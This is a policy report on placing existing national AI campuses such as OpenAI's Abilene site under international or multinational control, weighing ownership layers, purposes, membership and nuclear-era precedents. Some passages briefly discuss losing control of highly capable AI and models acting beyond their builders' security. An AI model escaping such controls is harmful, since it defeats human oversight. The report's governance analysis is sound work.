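# Converting national AI campuses to international or multinational control

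## What it means to put an AI campus under international control

An AI campus is a group of data centre buildings on one site that share power and networking and can work together on one AI job. Companies build the largest ones to train and run the most capable AI models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, points out that more computing power at a single site makes it easier to train a stronger model. Governments that wanted to slow or steer AI development might therefore agree on a facility cap, an upper limit on how much computing power a single site may hold. No such cap exists today. If one came into force, the largest campuses would already be over the limit, with chips installed and customers using them.

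Conversion moves decisive control over an existing national AI campus to a body answerable to several states, while the campus stays in use. Governments could instead exempt such campuses, divide each into smaller unconnected sites, shrink them by removing chips, or dismantle them. In this report, the joint body is the body that takes control of a converted campus, whatever its legal form. The host state is the state where the campus stands, and the operator is the company or agency that runs it day to day, whoever owns it.

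The attraction of converting a campus rather than shutting it down is that expensive machinery keeps working. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a one-year delay in starting up would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. That estimate is for a late start, not a shutdown, but it gives some idea of what idle chips cost, and the campuses in question are several times the size of that data centre.

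### The campus at Abilene, Texas

OpenAI's Stargate campus at Abilene is a good example because Epoch AI has tracked its construction building by building through satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the capital cost of the eight buildings at $31.2 billion and their computing power at about 1.02 million H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, a unit used to compare sites with different hardware. The chips at Abilene are newer than the H100, and there are fewer than 1.02 million of them. Epoch AI estimates that the first building holds 50,000, which would mean roughly 400,000 on the campus if the other seven buildings hold the same number.

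The computing equipment can draw 824 megawatts. Other sources, including Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, a survey of the project's American sites, give a higher figure of 1.2 gigawatts, presumably because it includes cooling and other overheads. Anyone drafting a cap in units of power would have to specify which figure counts.

Workers began clearing the land in May 2024, and the first building was running about sixteen months later. Oracle, the software and cloud company, confirmed in September 2026 that it had handed over six of the eight buildings to its customer. Epoch AI estimates from the earlier buildings' timelines that the last two followed by early November. On that estimate, the whole campus took about two and a half years to build.

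Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In September 2024 the largest site was Colossus 1, with 100,000 H100-equivalents. A single building at Abilene now has 127,000. If talks on a cap took two years and the trend held, the largest site at the signing would have about eleven times the capacity of the largest site at the first meeting, so negotiators could not draw up the list of campuses for conversion at the start.

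The word "site" also needs a careful definition. Under a purely illustrative cap of 500,000 H100-equivalents per site, Abilene would be at twice the limit if inspectors counted the whole campus, but well under it if they counted each building separately. Neighbouring sites are harder to classify. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts but changed its mind, and Microsoft took up the adjacent 900-megawatt site with the same developer. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* describes another campus under construction for OpenAI twenty kilometres away, with a projected 3.6 million H100-equivalents. On the definition given above, two neighbouring clusters are one campus if they share power and networking and can work on one job, even if a fence separates them or the leases are in different names.

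### Who holds which layer

Different parties hold different parts of the Abilene campus. Crusoe, an AI infrastructure company, built it. Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. Ownership of the land is less clear. gentic.news, a weaker source than Epoch AI, places the buildings on a 1,000-acre campus of the energy company Lancium and mentions a 15-year Oracle lease. In the table below, the entries marked "probably" are inferences from these roles.

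| Layer | Who holds it at Abilene | What the holder can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Land and buildings | Lancium (land), Crusoe (developer), Oracle (lease) | Control the gates, within the terms of the lease |
| Power supply | The on-site gas plant's operator and the grid utility | Cut some or all of the electricity |
| Chips | Oracle | Sell, remove or replace them |
| Network between the chips | Probably Oracle | Split the campus into smaller machines |
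| Operating software | Probably Oracle for the machines, OpenAI for its own jobs | Decide who logs in and what runs |
| Model weights | Probably OpenAI | Copy them elsewhere or delete them |
| Staff | Probably Crusoe, Oracle and OpenAI, each for its own part | Withdraw them |

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Unlike everything else in the table, they can be copied like any other file. Oracle no longer has a chip after handing it over, but OpenAI may still have a copy of the weights in another state after handing them over. A joint body could therefore take over the whole Abilene campus and still not have exclusive control of any model trained there.

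Lenders may also hold a claim. Private-credit funds now accept AI chips as collateral for loans, according to seldon.report's *The Undercurrent, Week 43* (2026), a newsletter that summarises other outlets' reporting. A lender with such a loan on a campus would have a say in its sale, since a creditor who can seize the chips on default will want to know who is about to own them.

Splitting these roles is normal in the industry. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier AI developers do not own the chips they use. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, for example, but its competitor Anthropic uses it. The division of roles also varies within Stargate. Vantage, another developer, is building the Shackelford campus, and SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, is due to own the hardware at two other Stargate sites. If a conversion treaty used one standard clause about "the owner", that clause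 would apply to a different company at each campus, and sometimes to the wrong one.

If a joint body bought the land and buildings at Abilene, it would hold title, which is legal ownership as distinct from possession or use. It would then be a landlord with a long-term tenant. Oracle's machines would go on running OpenAI's jobs, and the joint body could not choose a different job or even find out what the current one was. The purchase would also leave out most of the value, since Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that computing equipment makes up the large majority of the cost of building a data centre.

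In the opposite case, a party owns no property in Texas but holds the administrators' credentials and the cryptographic keys, which control what software the machines accept, which users get in and who can read the stored weights. That party could train a frontier model (one at or beyond the most capable level yet reached) from another continent. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of several hundred large systems, makes a milder version of this point. It notes that a system's location does not necessarily determine who uses it, because many systems are available remotely through cloud services.

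Governments face the same gap between presence and control. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compares where AI supply-chain firms have their headquarters with where the work takes place. Swiss companies are linked to nine positions in the chain, while activity in Switzerland accounts for one. Vietnamese companies are linked to one position, while activity in Vietnam accounts for four. Liu and Turobov conclude that neither kind of link establishes government control by itself. Their conclusion is about the whole supply chain, so applying it to software keys on a campus is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

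The key-holder's power is limited because somebody on the ground can always cut the electricity. Doing so would stop every job at once, including both hospital software and weapons research if both were running, but it wouldn't let anyone direct the work. A campus is converted only if the joint body can decide which jobs run and keep other jobs off the machines. Owning the building may help with that, but it may not be necessary. How many of the layers have to move, and how far, is a matter of degree.

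### Conversion and its neighbours

The joint body that controls a campus can be international or multinational. An international body, such as a treaty organisation, is open to states generally and has a procedure for admitting outsiders. A multinational body is a limited group of states, with or without companies, whose members can refuse any outsider that asks to join.

Foreign investment is different from international control. According to gentic.news, the shareholders of the Stargate venture include OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX. The project has capital from three countries but remains American, because the shareholders answer to their own investors and no group of governments directs what the machines do.

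Nationalisation transfers control from a company to its own government, which is the wrong direction for this purpose. It could still be a first step if the host state took over a campus in order to pass it on, but without that second transfer the campus would be under greater national control than before. Inspection does not change who controls a campus. Inspectors may count chips and read logs, but they report any problems to someone else who can act on them.

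A new joint laboratory is the easiest of these to confuse with conversion, since the finished institution might look much the same. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for "AI bridge powers", mid-sized economies with substantial AI resources. Members would pool their computing power, researchers and data to train frontier models together, with CERN and Airbus as precedents. In the terms used here, this is a multinational project that starts from the members' own hardware. The partnership would minimise its use of computing power in non-member states or owned by foreign companies, which effectively rules out a place like Abilene.

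Their plan to build a new laboratory avoids most of the problems of conversion, because a new site has no existing tenant or lease and no rival's model weights on its disks. But it would lack scale. The five "gigafactories" that the European Union plans would have more than 100,000 AI chips each, about a quarter of the number at Abilene. A new laboratory would also leave the campuses that are over the cap in place.

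### Whose campuses would change hands

Converting national AI campuses would mostly mean converting American ones. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, which leaves some 18 per cent for everyone else. The American share is rising, and reached 78 per cent of what the world added in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same data. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a world total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents. The Abilene campus alone comes to about 6 per cent of that, although the total has grown since.

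Older publications, including work by Abecassis and colleagues, put China's share at 15 per cent. That figure comes from Epoch AI's May 2025 count of large computing clusters, whereas the newer one is based on customs records and domestic chip production, so the drop from 15 to 10 per cent may reflect the change in method as much as a real change in China's share. The Chinese figures are uncertain in any case. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat counts of verified Chinese systems as lower bounds. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, and the middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the computing power in the country.

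Still, no plausible correction closes the gap between individual Chinese and American sites, and a facility cap applies to individual sites. Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest in China. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that it has roughly 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, and expects it to stay far behind until at least 2028. At 7 per cent, Horinger would fall below a cap set at one tenth of Colossus 2's computing power.

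The unit of the cap could change this. Each Chinese chip does less work, so China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number but 10 per cent by performance. Chinese chips also use more electricity for the same work. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the Chinese developer Z.ai had finished a one-gigawatt site with only domestic chips and had switched part of it on. A cap in megawatts would put that site in the same class as Abilene, but the site might well be allowed under a cap in H100-equivalents. American negotiators would therefore have an obvious reason to prefer megawatts, and Chinese negotiators to refuse.

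Other regions have little to convert. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe's AI data centres will reach a total of about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026, less than twice the capacity of the Abilene campus. All the major publicly reported European sites together appear to have less computing power than one Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana. Phillips-Robins and colleagues could not name any major operating site in Australia, Italy or South Korea. These states would enter negotiations as prospective members of a joint body, with money and votes to offer but no campus of their own at stake.

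Countries seeking international control would have to negotiate with one government and a few companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

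## Deciding what a converted campus is for and which states belong

Before giving up control of a campus such as Abilene, a government would want to know what the joint body planned to do with the machines. The planned use determines how large an exception to the cap the campus would need. It also determines what secrets the campus would hold, and therefore which states would accept one another as partners.

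A facility cap does not by itself limit what people train on a site. The total computation in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, the fraction of that speed they achieve in practice, and the running time. An H100 performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at peak in the arithmetic used for training. A site with 500,000 H100-equivalents, the illustrative cap, would perform about 1.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations if it ran at 40 per cent of its peak speed for 100 days. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A site that obeyed the cap could therefore do about 85 times as much training computation in those 100 days as GPT-4 took.

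Governments that worried about the models themselves would also need a training limit, a ceiling on the total computation in any single training run. Every converted campus needs an exemption from the facility cap to avoid being split up. Whether to exempt the joint body from the training limit too is a separate and more dangerous decision.

### Four possible purposes

The most ambitious purpose is to make the campus the world's only permitted frontier project. Most of the machines would usually work on one training run or experiments to prepare for it, while researchers tested intermediate versions of the model. The joint body would need exceptions to the facility cap and the training limit, while every other developer would have to stay below both. Governments would also have to lower the training limit over time, because better algorithms achieve the same ability with less computation.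 Belfield projects that a frontier run in 2030 could need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and five gigawatts of power. Abilene has about one million H100-equivalents, so a single converted campus could not keep up with that trend, though it would not need to if everyone else had stopped frontier training.

Safety research would use the campus for many smaller jobs. *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, an essay by former OpenAI employee Brundage, gives examples of what a shared project could do. Companies would attack one another's models to find weaknesses, outside scientists would study the inner workings of the most capable systems in a secure setting, and AI systems would carry out safety research under human supervision. Most of this work could be done within the ordinary training limit. Much of it would also fit on a site below the facility cap, so it is a rather weak reason to keep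 a million H100-equivalents together. The exception is automated research, which can use almost any amount of computing power.

A campus that ran existing models for public benefit would look much like a commercial data centre. Hospitals, universities and ministries would send requests, and the operator would ration them and filter out dangerous ones. Arab News' *Public AI is the new multilateralism* describes a related idea, an "Airbus for AI" that would train open base models and offer them as free infrastructure for others to build on. Such a project would go beyond running existing models, and it would need an exception to the training limit if it trained at the frontier. Running finished models would require no such exception. It also wouldn't require a campus-sized machine, because each copy of a model occupies only a small group of connected chips. The joint body could cut the network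 links between the buildings at Abilene and still answer requests. If the treaty then counted each building as a separate site, the campus would need no exception to the illustrative cap.

The last possibility is to keep the campus idle as a reserve. Guards would patrol, technicians would maintain the cooling equipment, and inspectors would check the seals on the network cabinets. The treaty would allow the hardware to exceed the facility cap as long as nobody used it. It would also have to specify who could order a restart and on what grounds, which might include a state breaking the cap elsewhere. Keeping the campus idle would be expensive. The estimate by Phillips-Robins and colleagues for a one-year delay would come to over $4 billion at Abilene if scaled up in proportion to power. The chips would also age in the meantime. A reserve makes most sense as a temporary arrangement, for example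 during the months between the handover and the members' agreement on another use.

### What the published proposals would do with existing campuses

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed an early and unusually strict version of the sole frontier project. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition but usually means AI that matches or outperforms people at most intellectual or economically valuable work. The consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to train models above a set amount of computation. Member states would ban larger training runs elsewhere and require cloud companies to block them. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical images, would be unaffected.

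The consortium would start with models at about the level of GPT-4, which was then the largest in use, and look for designs that are easier to interpret and have clearer bounds on what they can do. Its researchers would try to match existing abilities with a system they could prove safe, and only then expand it slowly. If they could not prove it safe, they would stop building and wait for new evidence. This early work would use little of a modern campus's capacity. At 40 per cent of peak speed, Abilene could repeat GPT-4's training computation in about 14 hours.

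Despite its name, the consortium would be international in the sense used here, because Hausenloy and colleagues want an early and credible commitment that all nations can join. They suggest the United States and China as possible champions. They would open the ban to many states but limit the most advanced research to a few, and members without access to the laboratory would still share in the benefits.

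Hausenloy and colleagues do not discuss what would happen to existing data centres, and two of their requirements would make conversion difficult. The facility would have to be in a geopolitically neutral place, so a campus in Texas would not qualify. Its computers would also have no connection to the internet, whereas large campuses usually serve distant customers. They also mention a looser network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories. That would suit conversion better, since several states could each contribute a campus, but they warn that it would weaken security and control.

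Several different proposals are called "CERN for AI". Chatham House describes the main function of CERN, the particle physics laboratory founded near Geneva in 1954, as providing physicists with infrastructure that would otherwise be prohibitively expensive. States might share a machine for the same reason, but the comparison doesn't settle what they would use it for. *CERN for AI*, from the International Center for Future Generations (CFG), proposes a European institution whose core mission would be trustworthy AI. It would spend €30–35 billion on computing over three years, which is in the same range as the capital cost of Abilene. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* models the organisation on ARPA, the American agency that funds high-risk research. In *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*, a guest post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog, Koukoulopoulos (2026) wants scientists to organise a collective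 response after OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

Seven European countries have launched a non-profit AI laboratory in Paris, with public computing time and €800 million in private commitments over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027. That funding is about a thirtieth of what Abilene cost. The founders want to rely less on American and Chinese providers, which is a different purpose from bringing those providers' campuses under shared control.

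Brundage's version of a CERN for AI comes closer to conversion. A growing coalition of companies and countries would go through four steps:

1. Design and build highly secure chips and data centres.
2. Speed up safety research, and agree on a plan for making AI more capable than people without losing control of it.
3. Pool computing power, engineers and trade secrets to carry out the plan.
4. Distribute the results, some as weaker models and some through remote access.

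Brundage puts security first because thieves could otherwise steal whatever the project had just invented. He acknowledges that the steps would overlap.

Brundage leaves open whether the project should start from scratch or build on the existing industry, but the essay contains parts of both. He describes today's AI data centres as either large and insecure or secure and small, so the coalition would build new ones that are large and secure. Companies would also pledge their existing computing power in small, matching steps. One might pledge 1 per cent, a second would match it, and the first would then go to 3 per cent. This is a sensible way to build trust among rivals, but it fits badly with a facility cap. Pledging 3 per cent of a campus that is twice the limit does not bring it under the limit, so the rest would have to come under joint control, be shut down or be moved elsewhere by the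 date the cap took effect.

*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) compares a joint laboratory with a national "AGI Manhattan Project". It is a design paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian research institute. It takes Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous viruses, as the precedent for the joint laboratory's rules and decision-making, and also covers protecting secrets and responding to a global threat from advanced AI. The published summary does not list taking over existing campuses among the paper's main topics, but the precedent would affect how they are converted. Engineers design a high-containment laboratory around the hazard from the beginning, whereas contractors built the Abilene campus for speed and cheap power. A joint body that wanted comparable containment there would need a large refit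 before doing any dangerous work.

Another proposal would set up an international organisation to concentrate most frontier computing power in a few secure places, starting with today's large training centres and merging them over time. Research above a set threshold could take place only at these sites. The organisation could use advanced AI for a short list of purposes, mainly to develop safe systems and strengthen defences. Member states would later regain some of the capacity for approved and monitored uses. A sufficiently large minority of members could force a pause in AI progress against the organisation's wishes.

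This is closer to conversion than any of the CERN-style proposals, but the plan relies on states to grant the necessary authority, and Oracle owns the chips at Abilene. The plan also places facilities far from population centres so that states could destroy a captured one as a last resort, whereas the Abilene site was not chosen with that in mind.

### China inside or outside

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that a race for advanced AI is dangerous because the country that comes second might face annihilation in a war, and a country that saw itself falling behind would have a reason to attack before it was too late. They rule out disarmament because a state that gives up advanced AI also loses the medicine and economic growth that the same models would have produced, whereas a state that gives up missiles can spend the money on hospitals.

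They also assume that models can be copied at almost no cost, so the leader could let its rival catch up at any moment by sharing its best one. A promise alone would not be credible, because either side could hide its best model and hand over a worse one. Goldstein and Salib therefore want the two governments to pool their AI investment in one laboratory and make it the best in the world. It would merge a leading company from each country, such as OpenAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and produce two versions of each model, one adjusted to each country's politics and values. The countries would also split the computing power for running models roughly equally.

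That last condition is a much bigger demand than the merger. If the rule covered all AI chips, the American share of the world's AI computing power would fall from 72 to 41 per cent and China's would rise from 10 to 41. Based on Stanford HAI's world total, that would shift more than five million H100-equivalents, or about five campuses the size of Abilene. Goldstein and Salib do not say where the capacity would come from. Converted campuses are one possible source, since China could receive a right to use chips in Texas without any being shipped across the Pacific. Chinese officials would then have to accept that their share depended on American electricity and police.

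A facility cap would also fix a weak point in Goldstein and Salib's argument. Their joint laboratory removes the race only while it stays ahead of every secret national project, and they rely on talent and money to keep it ahead. With a cap in force, a secret competitor would have to outspend two governments and also hide a very large building.

Belfield shares this fear of a race but reaches the opposite conclusion about China. He proposes a partnership of the American government, its democratic allies and the leading Western companies, and calls a project with China "neither feasible nor desirable". He argues that geopolitical rivals cooperate at CERN and on the International Space Station, the usual precedents, because neither has much military use, whereas frontier AI does. He also considers the risk that a member would steal the models very high. His preferred comparison is the F-35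 fighter programme, in which allies pay part of the cost and get some of the technology while the United States stays in charge.

Belfield's case for the partnership depends on its members keeping a secure lead. American allies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, so together they could stay far enough ahead to take their time over safety. He compares the partnership with a purely private project and a purely national one on seven criteria, using his own judgment rather than measurements. It ranks first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility.

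Belfield's partnership would begin with a new cluster on American soil, built with chips it had ordered in advance, and existing projects would join later. Manufacturers would sell the most advanced chips first, and eventually perhaps only, to the partnership, so a company that wanted to train at the frontier would have to join. Older chips would go to licensed organisations in member states. This method would bring in the companies but let their present campuses become outdated, so it is poorly suited to enforcing a cap that those campuses already exceed. Belfield also expects Washington to make the final decisions after consulting its allies, so under the definition used here, the campus would still be a national one with foreign partners.

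The two proposals differ most sharply on leaks. Goldstein and Salib welcome them because they want parity, and a secret that passes from one side to the other brings parity closer. In Belfield's view, a leak destroys the lead that the project's safety depends on. The disagreement is about whether the world is safer with two equal powers or with one group clearly ahead, so better security would not settle it.

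Some evidence since 2024 counts against relying on a lead. Z.ai's one-gigawatt site in China runs entirely on domestic chips, so controlling the chip supply gives less leverage than it did. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person), and they urge the United States to avoid provoking such a race. An allied project that announced it intended to stay ahead might provoke one. Belfield himself accepts that adversaries could feel threatened, and he proposes letting them inspect the project without joining it.

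Which states should belong to a converted campus depends largely on who set the cap. If the United States and its allies imposed it through their control of the chip supply, a joint allied body would be the natural owner of a campus allowed to exceed it. If China signed the cap as an equal party, it would be unlikely to agree that only its rival's alliance could own machines above the limit. It would want membership, or inspection rights strong enough to serve the same purpose.

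The purpose of the campus could make it easier to admit China. Belfield's worry about theft is strongest for a frontier project, where the newest methods and weights would be on site. It is much weaker for a campus that runs models already available to the public, and weaker still for an idle reserve, which has almost nothing to steal except the hardware. A joint body could therefore admit China to a public-benefit campus early and leave frontier work for later, if at all.

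Brundage takes a position between the two. The United States would lead, joined early by its closest intelligence partners, the European Union, and the chip-making countries Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. He thinks the coalition cannot put off the question of China for long. Abecassis and colleagues would leave out both the United States and China, and they point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in other countries. That talent would make those countries useful members of a joint body.

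### Whether an exemption defeats the cap

Critics of the consortium object that its special permission contradicts the reason for having a limit. The argument has four steps:

1. States adopt the limit because nobody knows how to build AI beyond a certain level safely.
2. This ignorance is the same for a company, an army and an international body.
3. If any of them loses control of such a system, the harm falls on everyone.
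4. An exempt international body would therefore bring back the danger that the limit was meant to remove.

The critics also see a dilemma in where to set the limit. If states set it low enough to be sure that slightly larger systems are harmless, they will want to exceed it for their own important projects. If they set it high enough for the danger to be real, the joint body should not exceed it either. The public can also understand a rule that nobody may build something because it could kill everyone, but is harder to persuade that it is too dangerous for anyone except the joint body.

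Some treaty drafts would forbid even a jointly controlled campus from developing superintelligence. The best-known version of the argument for such a ban is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) breaks that argument into separate claims and reproduces a treaty article that forbids states to develop superintelligence "by any means". That wording would also cover a joint body, because its members would still be seeking to develop superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), accepts that some beneficial AI would be lost.

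Supporters of a joint project can reply that it does matter who the builder is, because a builder without rivals is freer to be careful. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would push developers to lower their safety standards and governments to weaken their rules. A project with no competitor is free of that pressure. This is a good answer to the claim that all builders are alike, but it does not address the first step of the argument, because caution helps builders who have a safe method and are tempted to skip parts of it much more than it helps builders who have no safe method.

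Brundage argues that a single project far ahead of the others would have time to slow down if its safety work fell behind. But a cap with no exempt builder would give researchers just as much time, and probably more. The argument supports an exemption only if safety research cannot advance without new, more capable models to study. That might prove true at some point, but even Hausenloy and colleagues would have their consortium work on models at the existing level in the first stage.

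Better security is another advantage. RAND, an American research organisation, grades the protection of model weights from level 1 to level 5. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, while levels 4 and 5 are meant for attacks by states. Belfield reported in 2024 that no company had reached level 3. Brundage wants level 5 in place before the joint project pushes capabilities further. Such security makes theft and misuse less likely, but it protects much less against the model itself, because the members would build a powerful system to use its output, which has to leave the building.

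The most convincing reply is that a joint body could stop its own work. Hausenloy and colleagues make stopping part of the consortium's mandate, and Brundage would slow the project down if it failed to meet an agreed level of risk. He concedes that the delay could last only so long, because outsiders would be catching up. A well-enforced cap would allow a longer delay, so his project would gain more from a cap than the essay suggests.

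But stopping only works if the warning comes in time. Hausenloy and colleagues themselves observe that current models often show unexpected abilities, some of which become evident only after the models are released to millions of users. An institution whose staff, budget and prestige depended on the next training run would also have reasons to treat an ambiguous warning as harmless. A rule that lets a minority of member states order a pause would help counter those incentives, but it would not reveal unexpected abilities any earlier.

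On balance, the objection succeeds against a joint body with standing permission to train beyond the limit. It is much weaker against one that controls an oversized campus but obeys the same training limit as everyone else. Members could still raise that limit later if the evidence justified it, either for everyone or for the converted campus alone. They would then decide openly on one training run, with the safety case in front of them, instead of years earlier in the founding treaty.

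The objection therefore applies in full to the sole frontier project. It applies only partly to safety research, because the limit allows studying existing models but not training a more dangerous model in order to study it. Hausenloy and colleagues also warn that methods invented for safer designs could, if leaked, make the largest current models much more capable.

Using a campus to run existing models for public benefit avoids most of the objection. But Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering, so a campus running many of them could speed up the development of their successors without training any models itself. The joint body would therefore have to restrict what the models were used for as well as which models it ran. A campus held idle in reserve would not raise this problem until someone proposed to switch it on.

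The critics' argument also has a premise that not everyone accepts. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* treats as separate questions whether current techniques can reach superintelligence, whether building it would be catastrophic, and whether a country should dismantle its frontier development now. A government could accept that building superintelligence would be catastrophic and still keep its campuses running on other work, for example by converting them to public-benefit use.

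### A joint laboratory or an inspection agency

Other critics think that campaigning for a CERN for AI wastes scarce political attention, because AI safety is short of enforcement and political will, not research. They say the project would clearly help if all the leading companies paused and merged into it, but that this will not happen. They expect instead a new public laboratory that stays a few generations behind the companies and has no effect on what they do. They want governments to agree on red lines first, and then create an inspection agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and inspects nuclear sites. Supporters of this plan can point out that heads of leading AI companies have also called for something like the IAEA.

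The European laboratory fits the critics' prediction fairly well so far. Its budget is small compared with its competitors' budgets, and its founders are mainly concerned about dependence on foreign suppliers. Frazier (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, would reverse the critics' priorities. He argues that AI is at too early a stage to regulate and that an international research body has the best chance of detecting its risks. This argument was easier to defend in 2024 than it is now, and a research body could not make anyone act on its findings.

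A better answer is that the international agency and the joint project need each other. The Future of Life Institute (2024) describes an agency that monitors computing power and is backed by restrictions on chip imports. It pairs this agency with a joint project that gathers frontier training runs in one facility, and the agency would supervise the models that leave the facility. Belfield likewise wants an international agency to oversee his partnership and the organisations that receive its models. In both designs, inspectors watch the joint project as well as everyone else, so the project does not certify its own compliance.

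Conversion is less exposed to the distraction argument than a new laboratory is, because the question arises only after governments have agreed on a cap. By then they have drawn their red line and need inspectors to enforce it, and they still have to decide what to do with the campuses that exceed it. The critics' doubts about mergers still apply. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which takes the satellite organisation Intelsat as its model, includes a draft treaty, but drafting a treaty is easier than persuading rival companies to work in one organisation. A joint body that only ran existing models would need the companies' machines and a licence to use their models, but it would not need their research teams to merge. Inspectors could begin counting the machines long before the members had agreed on what to run.

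## Deciding how much control to transfer

A joint body's role at a campus could range from counting the machines to owning the site and running it with its own staff. In between, governments could let the joint body veto certain uses, seat its delegates on the board that manages the site, or give it ownership while a national company continues to run the machines. The entries in the table are inferences from what such arrangements usually involve.

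| Arrangement | What the joint body can prevent | What it can order | What it can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection of a privately owned site | Nothing directly | Nothing | The number of chips, their power use and roughly what they are doing |
| Foreign veto over certain uses | The uses on an agreed list | A halt to those uses | Whatever the operator must disclose to get permission |
| Joint management | Any job that its delegates can block | Jobs and security rules, if the board agrees | The full schedule of jobs and the access logs |
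| Joint ownership with a national operator | Sale or removal of the hardware | Whatever the operating contract allows | Whatever the contract obliges the operator to report |
| Ownership and operation by the joint body | Any job | Any job, and changes of staff | Everything its own staff can see |

Suppose OpenAI wanted to start a training run at Abilene that other governments thought dangerous. Inspectors could tell those governments about the run, but the governments would then have to put pressure on Washington. A joint body with a veto could refuse permission, but OpenAI would decide what to run instead. Joint managers could replace the run with a medical project, if they could agree on one. If the joint body owned the campus and had hired Oracle to run it, its power to stop the run would depend on the contract. If it employed the administrators itself, it could leave the run off the schedule.

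The table is ordered by property rights, but control doesn't rise steadily with them. An owner who has signed a contract that gives the operator wide discretion may know less about the machines than a delegate on a management board that owns nothing.

### The 1946 case for full ownership

The classic argument for complete control dates from 1946. That January, a committee under Dean Acheson, the American Under Secretary of State, asked five consultants to study the international control of atomic energy. David Lilienthal chaired the group, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, began with the plan that most people then favoured. Each country would run its own mines and reactors and promise not to make bombs, and foreign inspectors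 would check. After seven weeks, all five consultants agreed that this would not work.

The consultants' reasoning was partly technical. Much of the work needed for nuclear power is also needed for a bomb, so inspectors at a national plant would have to work out what its operators intended. The inspectors would also have to know as much as the operators about a quickly changing field because, as the consultants remarked, nobody can search intelligently for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of.

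The consultants gave more weight to the human difficulties. One plant for enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion would need about 300 inspectors, who would question staff of every rank and keep track of scientists and probably students. Good scientists would not want a job that consisted of auditing and looking for bad faith. The host country would resent the intrusion, and they expected Americans to find it as obnoxious as anyone else would. Each country would also suspect its rivals of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat first.

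Barnard and colleagues proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would itself do all dangerous atomic work. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and do all research on atomic explosives. It would also take over existing American plants such as Oak Ridge and Hanford, so the plan called for converting national facilities as well as creating a new institution.

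The main advantage was that inspectors would no longer have to judge anyone's purpose. If only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium, finding any other uranium mine would be enough to prove a violation. The Authority's staff would also keep up with the science because they would be doing it, and national laboratories that would have resented them as police might welcome them as advisers.

Full ownership applied only to the dangerous part of the field. Countries and companies could still run research reactors under licence, and later power reactors too, with "denatured" fuel that nobody could readily use in a bomb. The consultants expected the Authority's plants to supply about half of all nuclear power, with the other half open to competition.

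### Why the plan failed

Bernard Baruch, the American representative, presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) called for "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities. The Authority could therefore run a plant without owning it, but it would have to own the fissionable material the plant produced. Under a similar arrangement at an AI campus, Oracle would keep the chips, and the joint body would control the job schedule and own the resulting model weights.

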